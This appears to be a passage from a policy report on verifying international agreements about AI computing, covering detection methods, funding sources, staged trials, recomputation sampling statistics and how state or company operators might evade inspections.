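| Method | Most advanced test | Attempts to cheat | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation and confidential computing | Demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic | None reported | Between laboratory demonstration and field trial |
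| Recomputation of inference | Cankaya, on rented NVIDIA chips | None | Laboratory demonstration, with a pilot under way |
| Network tap at the edge of a data centre | Specification only | None | Research |
| The chip's own readings | Rahman and Tajdari, 152 workloads | 59 disguised workloads | Laboratory demonstration |
| Current probe on the power cable | Gargiulo and Kulp, one H200 chip | Four disguises | Laboratory demonstration |
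| Power meter for a whole building | Kimpson and colleagues, simulation | Eight simulated strategies | Research |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Academic work on proofs of inference | None reported | Research, with early demonstrations |

In the power studies, the same people designed the detectors and the disguises. This is a sensible way to begin, but an operator with billions of dollars at stake would try harder to avoid detection and would not publish its method. The accuracy figures are not comparable because each team used its own workloads. At Freiburg, the xenon systems sampled the same air side by side, but AI verification has had no equivalent comparison.

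A testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing may come closest to an independent test. Amodo describes racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the verification equipment. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is much better than having inventors test their own devices, though a research cluster has no customers to protect or forbidden project to hide. Amodo's description includes no results.

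The first stage is also incomplete. The IAEA lists and ranks what its inspectors need, but no organisation has the authority to do this for AI. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. Without that decision, a team could spend years perfecting a detector for AI training and then find that governments had agreed to limit something else.

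### What researchers want to do next

The most common request is for a place where two rivals can check each other's secret information. Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the things to start early, and Baker and colleagues call for small trusted clusters of chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, July 2025) describes one scheme that combines a mutually verified data centre with purpose-built devices in ordinary data centres. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people reached a similar outline at a workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It combined devices that fit existing data centres with a checking facility that strictly limits what information can leave.

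Researchers agree less about whether to put the verification tools inside the chips. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) emphasises mechanisms built into hardware, provided the hardware is trustworthy. According to the AViD account, reports from inside a data centre would probably not be enough against a powerful state, and it favours adding outside measurements. Baker and colleagues would use both, along with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, so that a cheat would have to defeat several independent checks. The case for outside sensors is stronger for an agreement between great powers, because neither side has much reason to trust the other's chips.

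Expectations for power sensors have improved. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a determined state could probably fool such sensors, and preferred to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, the chips in a group of 128 could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough for the text that inference produces but too slow for efficient training across groups. A year later, Baker and colleagues listed sensor design and models of power use as open problems. The 2026 studies have made progress on both, but only for one chip and a simulated building.

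Most of the recent work concerns inference, partly because there is commercial demand for it. A company may want proof that a supplier is running the model it promised, and Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype for this. But an agreement might well be about training, for which there is less commercial demand. The AViD account lists checks on training as a direction for future research. It also proposes using AI models as confidential inspectors and avoiding the need to replace equipment in existing data centres.

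The Oxford report estimates that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. That effort has arguably not begun, because barely 50 people work in the field.

These agendas are not fully independent. Miles Brundage helped write both the Baker and the Oxford reports, Scher also contributed to the Oxford one, and Baker presented a proposal at AViD. The Singapore document had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some at Chinese universities and companies, but it covers AI safety in general and cites the Baker and Oxford reports when it discusses verification. The Singapore document is therefore better evidence of broad support for the research than of its feasibility. Cankaya's workshop report calls the community working on treaty verification in mainland China "essentially nonexistent".

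### Who pays, and what governments have been asked to do

Much of the known support comes from private donors and nonprofits. Pivotal Research supported the current-probe study. The AViD organisers offered quick research grants, the funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field, and IFP offered $10,000 for each winning proposal. Governments have also paid for some work, including Lucid's red team and a 2025 study of devices that could oversee AI chips, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. Cankaya's workshop report still lists talent and funding as the main shortages.

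Hardware makes AI verification research expensive. According to IFP, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By IFP's count, more than 1,300 people signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" AI research that AI systems do themselves. IFP points out that the letter gives little justification for its claims and could cover many different policies. IFP still supports preparing the tools, because without them a targeted limit might turn into a general pause.

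IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry to set goals, pay for research and share test hardware. It also recommends research programmes at the federal agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

The most useful proposal for testing is a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for breaking the rules undetected or for proving that another team had broken them. The actors who played Maridia in the Jordan exercise had no such incentive. IFP concedes that even this contest could not match what a major power's intelligence service might do.

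American leadership could make other governments less willing to trust the results. IFP accepts this risk because it thinks speed matters more than international approval at the start. That may be right for early prototypes, but the longer other countries wait to examine the designs, the harder it will be to change anything they object to.

IFP also urged Washington to use its September 2026 dialogue with China to begin discussing which verification technologies the two countries would use, and whether they or a third party would do the checking. It wants the ten members of an international network of national AI institutes to develop common methods with similar bodies elsewhere, including in China. American and Chinese developers use large amounts of computing power in third countries, so a purely bilateral system would leave gaps.

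According to IFP, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have publicly suggested that they would support managing the pace of AI development. Rules within one country would need less new technology than rules between countries. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules today, but warns that limiting only American companies could put them at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals. Scher and Thiergart argue that between countries, inspectors with good access to data centres could often make up for missing instruments.

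If governments want an agreement before the tools are ready, IFP expects them to rely on intelligence agencies and on intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

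## Funding, trial and approval stages for an AI verification body

If governments want AI verification tools to be ready before they sign an agreement, someone has to pay for trials, run them and decide what counts as a pass. Published proposals cover parts of this. IFP describes testbeds and contests, mainly for the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty with a technical body that would choose the verification methods. The treaty would halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans worldwide, but much of its institutional design could also serve a milder agreement.

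Neither proposal sets out a full path from prototype to routine use. The order of stages suggested here and most of the conditions for passing them are inferred from nuclear practice.

### Four sources of money

An AI verification body could draw on regular dues from member states, voluntary national programmes, company fees and philanthropy. The table contains inferences about how each source would probably work.

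| Source | Who would set priorities | Who would probably own the method | What would happen if a payer left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dues | Member states, through a council that adopts the budget | The verification body | The whole budget would shrink, but the body would keep the method |
| Voluntary national programmes | Each donor government, choosing from the body's list of needs | A national laboratory or contractor, which would license it to the body | Work on that donor's projects would stop, perhaps including repairs |
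| Company fees | The body, if fees were compulsory | The body, except for anything a company built itself | A company could escape only by closing or moving its data centres |
| Philanthropy | A foundation or the judges of a prize | The grant holder, unless the grant required open publication | The project would end with the grant |

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, dues would come from the members of an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China. The technical body would lead research on better verification methods, so its regular budget would include research, unlike the IAEA's. But the Council would adopt the budget by consensus, so either country could hold up money for a method that might expose it. If the two paid equal shares, which the draft does not specify, the departure of one would halve the budget. A wider membership would reduce that risk but not remove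 it, as late payments at the CTBTO show.

Dues would also have to cover expensive buildings. IFP cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a highly secure data centre for running AI models would cost $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a full-scale one. Such a data centre would have a different purpose from a neutral centre for recomputation but would need similar protection. The full-scale version would cost as much as the CTBTO spends in two to two and a half years.

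National programmes could start sooner because the agencies already exist. Baker and colleagues list national AI institutes and the American military research agency DARPA as possible funders. IFP adds that the US National Science Foundation has set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for a scheme that could support verification research, among many other subjects. But China would want to take a DARPA-funded device apart before trusting it, and would need to know who could repair it if American funding stopped. A verification body could therefore insist on receiving the full design, and the right to manufacture it, before the first field trial.

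IFP suggests that AI companies donate hardware for testbeds, but does not propose a verification fee. It proposes that data-centre developers pay into a fund for the electricity grid, and thinks this fund could raise $15–25 billion over five years from the largest cloud companies alone. A verification fee set at one per cent of that would raise $30–50 million a year, about what IFP expects an ideal cluster for prototypes to cost. A fee of this size looks affordable if companies pay in proportion to their computing capacity. If they paid per inspection, they would save money whenever inspectors came less often. Governments could collect the fee so that a company in dispute with the inspectors could not withhold it.

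Foundations can pay for work now, without waiting for governments to agree. IFP says a verification consortium could run on philanthropy alone but expects government involvement to be crucial. Prizes suit well-defined problems because the funder pays only for a solution. They are much less suitable for maintenance because they reward a detector that works on the day of the contest but don't pay for repairs years later.

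Foundations and national programmes could reasonably pay for research and early tests, with dues paying for later trials, approval and routine use. Decisions at the later stages matter most to the companies and states under inspection, so funding for those stages should not depend on any single company or state.

Governments could share these costs through a joint fund for trials before agreeing on limits for AI. Harack and colleagues examined five families of AI agreement and found that pooling resources for a common goal is already quite verifiable, because joint institutions usually give their members enough information about how they use the resources.

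### When inspected companies supply the experts

An AI verification body would depend heavily on the companies it was meant to inspect. They run large data centres, know how the chips behave under load and employ many of the engineers who could test a method. IFP wants industry to help lead the consortium that decides what to verify. Even honest companies might steer the consortium towards claims they can easily prove. A company hosting a trial could also choose its best-run data centre and a workload that is simple to check.

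Under the American law on government prize contests, an agency may accept private money for a prize but may not give the donor special consideration in return. A verification body could apply the same rule to companies that host trials, giving them no early sight of the test material, no say over the pass mark and no lighter inspections later.

It could also divide responsibilities between the company and an independent trial board. The company would decide how visitors move safely around its building, and the board would choose the workloads, hold the answers and write the report. Each method would have to pass at the sites of two competing companies, preferably in different countries. The board could buy some of the test chips through ordinary dealers, because a manufacturer that knew their purpose could prepare them specially. Experts on loan would take no part in decisions about their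 employer's products.

These rules would slow the work and deter some experts in a field that has few. But excluding companies would be worse, because operators are well placed to notice practical problems early. At the IAEA, a hot-cell operator explained why the first sampling kit was impractical. Participants in the workshop that Cankaya described found that devices for reading network traffic could conflict with the encryption that the most secure data centres may need.

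### Six tests from the bench to routine use

The sequence starts once researchers have a working prototype. Until an agreement creates a verification body, participating governments could appoint the trial board themselves, much as governments appointed the seismologists who tested a monitoring network before the test-ban treaty.

| Stage | Payer | Decision-maker | Evidence needed to pass | Reason to stop |
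|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test with known answers | Foundations or national programmes | Independent laboratory | Rates of missed detection and false alarm on coded samples | Errors that nobody can explain |
| Cooperative data-centre trial | National programmes, with company equipment | Trial board | Real workloads checked at two or more sites, with costs and lost records reported | Checks slow the data centre too much, or too many records go missing |
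| Trial with hidden violations | Joint government fund | Trial board, while a separate team holds the answers | Inspectors find most violations and rarely accuse an honest operator | A cheap way to cheat that nobody can block |
| Joint exercise with an operator defending its secrets | Participating governments | Those governments, advised by outside evaluators | Inspectors reach a sound conclusion without learning protected information | Inspectors can copy secrets, or the operator can alter results |
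| Provisional use to build baselines | Dues | Council of member states, for a fixed period | A stable record of normal results, with alarms resolved on time | Many alarms that inspectors cannot resolve |
| Routine use | Dues | Technical staff, within limits set by the council | Ordinary inspectors do as well on blind tests as the trial teams did | Performance falls, or a new way to cheat appears |

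For the bench test, someone other than the developer would prepare the samples and conceal which were false, as the IAEA does when it sends blanks to laboratories. The set should include genuine records that could be mistaken for false ones, such as a record made with an unusual software version. It should also include cases that are harder to tell apart than an ordinary chatbot and an enormous training run.

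The cooperative trial, in which nobody cheats, would show whether the method fits into a working data centre. The seismologists lost many messages in their 1984 test because of poor organisation, and AI logs could fail for similarly mundane reasons. The demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic is the closest thing so far to this stage. Baker and colleagues suggest arranging more pilots through voluntary company commitments and partnerships with national AI institutes.

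In the trial with hidden violations, a separate team would decide before each round whether to cheat. Some rounds should contain no violation, which would test for false accusations better than the Jordan exercise did. IFP's proposed contest would run on clusters using less than one megawatt, under mock rules such as "only inference is allowed". IFP also recommends that experts first look for ways to defeat each design on paper, because a live contest would probably not reveal threats such as blackmail of an employee or a back door built into the hardware.

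The board would need many rounds, because even with a method that misses 14% of violations in the long run, inspectors would have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 violations in a trial (0.86²⁰).

The joint exercise would test secrecy as well as detection. Scher and Thiergart warn that the information needed to repeat a computation might be among a government's most sensitive, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Organisers could plant harmless secrets in the operator's files, such as an invented project name, and check afterwards whether the inspectors had recovered them. The operator's security staff should take part and have an incentive to protect the planted secrets, perhaps a prize for each one they keep hidden.

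During provisional use, an unusual result could lead to questions but not to a finding of a breach. The IAEA spent about two years collecting baseline samples before routine environmental sampling began. A data centre's baseline would go out of date faster than one based on dust samples from an enrichment plant, because the data centre's software changes so often, so each baseline should have an expiry date. An operator might also cheat throughout the baseline period, making the violation look normal. Comparing similar data centres would help, unless all their operators were cheating in the same way.

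### A worked example: recomputation

Recomputation is a good example because its detection rate follows from simple probability. Suppose inspectors repeat a random sample of an operator's logged work, and a fraction f of the records is false. A single random check hits an honest record with probability 1 − f, so the chance that n checks all do is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

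P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, the probability that they find at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. For 95% detection, inspectors need roughly 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of records that are false. That is 3,000 checks if one record in 1,000 is false and 30,000 if one in 10,000 is.

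Computing power would not be a serious obstacle. Cankaya estimates that the basic arithmetic for 3,200 checks a day, on requests to a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, would occupy about three server processors. Imitating the AI chips' rounding would multiply that by at least ten, so the inspectors would need 30 or more.

False alarms need a separate test, in which every record is honest. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if 300 honest runs produce no false alarm, the board can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. That still allows about 100 false alarms in 10,000 checks. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the board would need about 30,000 honest runs without a false alarm.

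A 1% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem. If 1% of an operator's records were false, 10,000 checks would produce about 100 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The same number of checks on an honest operator would produce about 100 alarms, all of them false.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 runs are independent. An unchanged set-up gives identical results, so repeating it 300 times is closer to one test than to 300. The runs should therefore cover different chips, models, software versions and request lengths. For the same reason, repeating a suspicious check will not rule out every false alarm. A random fault would probably disappear, but a mismatch caused by a technician logging the wrong software version would return every time.

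### How an evader could defeat the calculation

The 95% figure applies only if the log contains all of the work, the inspectors choose records at random, the operator must hand over every record they choose, and the check always detects a false record. A clever operator would try to undermine each of these conditions.

The inspected party could leave forbidden work out of the log. No amount of sampling from the log would find that work, so inspectors would also need to account for all the chips and how their time was used, or monitor the data centre's network and power supply.

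It could make each false record hard to recognise. If a check catches a false record only with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing companies that run language models, gives an extreme case in which 10% of requests are false but each check has only a 1% chance of recognising a false one. An auditor would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one. That is still practical, but only if the auditor knows d, which the bench test and the trial with hidden violations should measure.

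An operator could also pack the violation into very few records. If it hides forbidden work in 1,000 of a log's ten million entries, f is 0.01%, and 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding any of those entries. Inspectors could respond by making records that used more computing time more likely to be selected. If the 1,000 records took up 1% of the total computing time, 300 checks would again detect them about 95% of the time. But the operator could understate how long they took, so the declared times would have to add up to what the chips could have done.

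False records can also come in groups. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of detection if one record in 1,000 were false. Those checks cover 50 batches of 64 requests each. If the operator falsified whole batches, the inspectors would have only 50 independent chances to find a false record, and the chance of detection would drop to about 5%. The inspectors could avoid this by checking one request from each of 3,200 batches, but they might have to recompute more work.

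The same problem occurs inside a single computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) presents a method in which an operator commits to a record of a model's calculation and then proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct. If one of 161 pieces is false and three are sampled, the chance of selecting the false one is 3/161, or 1.9%. Stronger proofs for each piece would not raise that chance. Over 100 independent audits, each with one false piece, the chance of catching at least one would rise to about 85%. But an operator that needed to cheat only once would have only a 1.9% chance of being caught.

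If the rules excused the loss of 1% of records, an operator could also avoid detection by losing the false ones. A missing record should therefore count as a failure unless the operator reported the loss before the inspectors chose which records to check. That choice also has to be unpredictable. Both sides could contribute to the random numbers used to make it, after the operator had fixed the contents of the log, so that neither could control the result.

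Even if all the assumptions hold, a 95% chance of detection deters only an operator that fears being caught. A government that needed just one forbidden training run, and was ready to leave the agreement afterwards, might accept that risk. The speed of the inspectors' checks would then matter as much as the number of records they checked.

### Who should approve a method

An independent panel could handle the technical part of approval by certifying what a method detects, how often it fails and which chips and software it covers. A council of member states could then make the political decision about where inspectors may use it and what access they need. The method's developers should answer the panel's questions but have no vote.

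In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would choose and update the methods, but any member of the Executive Council could veto its decisions. A veto is probably unavoidable between the United States and China, since neither would accept an accusation based on equipment it had rejected. However, a veto would also let either country block a method because it worked.

Under the draft, if the technical body decided that the available methods could not give enough assurance about a group of AI chips, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. A country that blocked every good method would therefore lose the use of its own chips. But this rule would also put great pressure on the technical staff, because one failed test could shut down a data centre worth billions of dollars. Staff might report problems more readily if they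 could lead to steps short of a shutdown. The draft would already let the technical body limit the speed of connections between chips, and inspectors could also visit more often.

The approval should also specify what inspectors can do with a result. A method with a 1% false-alarm rate may be good enough for choosing which records to examine again, but its result alone should not be enough to accuse a government. The council could approve the method first as a screening tool and later, with better evidence, as support for a formal finding.

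Devices that can both monitor chips and disable them need particular care. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation as a possible verification method. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. It would be safer to approve only the monitoring function and decide on remote deactivation separately.

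### When changes require retesting

The IAEA can use the same sampling cloth for decades, but an AI verification method may stop working after a software update. Cankaya's experiments show that only some changes alter the results of recomputation. The last column of the table is an inference about how much testing each change would need.

| Change | What researchers found | Possible retest |
|---|---|---|
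| Another chip of the same model | Identical results | Spot check |
| NVIDIA software 12.8 to 12.9, on A100 chips | Identical results | Short bench test |
| NVIDIA software 11.8 to 12.1, on A100 chips | Differences of 1–5% in the model's internal values | Full bench test |
| Chips from another manufacturer | Not tested; Cankaya expects the approach to transfer | Bench test and cooperative trial |
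| A new way of generating text | May need a modified check and extra records | Bench test and trial with hidden violations |
| Training instead of inference | Not tested; some routines add numbers in an unpredictable order | All stages |

Companies use new ways of generating text, such as speculative decoding, to reduce delays. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several words and a larger one checks them. *DiFR* (2025), which presents a way to verify inference despite small numerical differences, did not test its method on speculative decoding and notes that each version of the technique would need a slightly different verification check. An operator could therefore leave the tested conditions without intending to evade verification.

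Version numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much retesting is needed. Both software updates in the table could look routine to an operator, but only one changed the results. A verification body could keep a standard set of true and false records and run it whenever an operator announced an update. If the results changed, the body would repeat the full bench test.

A retest would need to include planted violations as well as honest records. The number of requests a chip handles together normally affects its rounding, so an inspector can detect unreported extra requests. Cankaya notes that some newer software, including that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, gives the same result regardless of that number. This makes honest work easier to reproduce but removes a clue to hidden work, so a retest with only honest records would show an improvement even though the method had become weaker.

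Retesting also needs a deadline, because operators will keep updating their software while a laboratory works through its queue. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could immediately change certain limits, such as the amount of computing allowed for training, if waiting posed a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This rule does not cover verification methods, but a similar one might work. Inspectors could use an adjusted method for 30 days while the laboratory retested it, and treat results from that period only as a reason to investigate further.

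### Publishing results without helping evaders

Governments and outside researchers cannot judge a method unless they know how it performed, but someone could learn to cheat from a detailed account of its failures. Harack suggests letting all parties inspect the code that performs a check while keeping some of the test content secret. If all of it were public, a developer could "teach to the test" and pass without respecting the rule's purpose. Some tests may also contain dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons.

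A trial report could therefore include the method, the number of tests, both error rates, the cost and the general types of failure. The board could withhold specific test questions and instructions for exploiting unfixed weaknesses. It should still publish the detection rate for the most successful form of cheating, because the average rate can be high even if one disguise works half the time, and a competent evader would choose that disguise.

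How much secrecy a method needs depends on how it works. An operator can know that inspectors will check 300 random records without knowing which ones they will pick. But if it knows exactly which power pattern sets off an alarm, it may be able to design its work to avoid it.

The trial contract should set the rules for publication before anyone knows the results. In the IAEA's environmental sampling trials, hosts could block publication, which left the public evidence incomplete. A company hosting an AI trial could be allowed to remove trade secrets from the published report, but not error rates or failures.

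A confidential version for governments would not fully solve the problem. In an agreement between the United States and China, the governments entitled to read it would also be the most capable potential evaders. A verification body should therefore assume that major states know how its methods work. Relying on random selection and several independent checks would be safer than relying on a secret design.

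### Does AI move too fast for this sequence?

Environmental sampling took about five years to get from the first field trial to routine use, and the ABACC-Cristallini method has taken much longer. AI chips usually last only a few years, and what inspectors need to detect under an AI agreement could change even faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. IFP gives a more recent figure of at least ten. If approval took three years, the training runs that inspectors had to detect could use 27 times less computing at the slower rate, and 1,000 times less at the faster one. A method tested only in giant data centres might therefore be inadequate by the time it was approved.

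This is a good reason to change how the stages work, but not to skip the testing. Some testing should be much quicker than in the nuclear field, because recomputation can produce thousands of results in a day, while an air sampler may produce one filter a week. Bench tests for a new chip could run while an older version is still in a data-centre trial. Gaps between test campaigns held up the Cristallini method, and steady funding could shorten such gaps. Trials should also include small clusters from the start, since inspectors may eventually need to monitor them.

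Other steps would remain slow. Governments have to examine each other's equipment, operators have to agree to visits, and engineers have to install devices in data centres that are already busy. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring mechanisms that are secure against a capable state, although less secure versions might be ready in months. They think existing chips could be retrofitted in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking them.

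If governments needed an agreement sooner, a council could allow provisional use after the trial with hidden violations and postpone the joint exercise. It would have to publish the remaining uncertainty and rely more on inspectors' physical access in the meantime. Skipping the trial with hidden violations would save less time than it appears to, because inspectors would not learn how people evade the method until a real dispute.

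### Would states host trials before an agreement?

Recent diplomacy gives some reason for doubt. In September 2026 China rejected calls from American AI leaders to slow development (Abdullahi, 2026, *China Fires Back at AI Slowdown Proposal Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting*). Days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. An alert system would require much less access than a trial in a data centre.

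Scher and colleagues allow for this reluctance. In their hypothetical timetable, verification research and voluntary information sharing start early. The United States and China test methods for checking how chips are used only later, while they negotiate limits. The seismologists' experience is more encouraging, since 37 countries joined their 1984 test when governments could not even agree to discuss a test ban. But those countries shared recordings of ground vibrations, which are much less sensitive than the inside of a leading AI data centre.

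Companies may have reasons to host trials even if their governments do not require them. Harack argues that a single verification system could show that a company complies with domestic law, customers' standards and international rules, which would reduce its costs. Scher and Thiergart note that many of the methods would be useful for domestic regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses another route that needs no treaty, in which countries could coordinate their domestic checks on AI computing and compare the results. This route is modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

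Chinese and American researchers also have some contact. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a team of Chinese, American and other researchers, examined the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries. Such a group could help design a trial that both sides would consider fair, although neither government would necessarily open a data centre for it.

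Neither government would have to reveal much in the early stages. A trial board could rent a small cluster in a third country and run publicly available models on it. American and Chinese teams could take turns as operator and inspector, and all the violations would be planted. This setup would be enough for the bench test and a first trial with hidden violations. A willing company could host the cooperative trial.

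The joint exercise would be much harder to arrange, because it needs an operator with real secrets and a government willing to let foreign inspectors near them. Good results from earlier trials might not persuade a government to allow this. Participants at the workshop Cankaya described disagreed about how much tested, ready-to-use tools would change political leaders' decisions. Governments may postpone the exercise until they are seriously negotiating, and by then they would need the earlier results to decide which methods to include.
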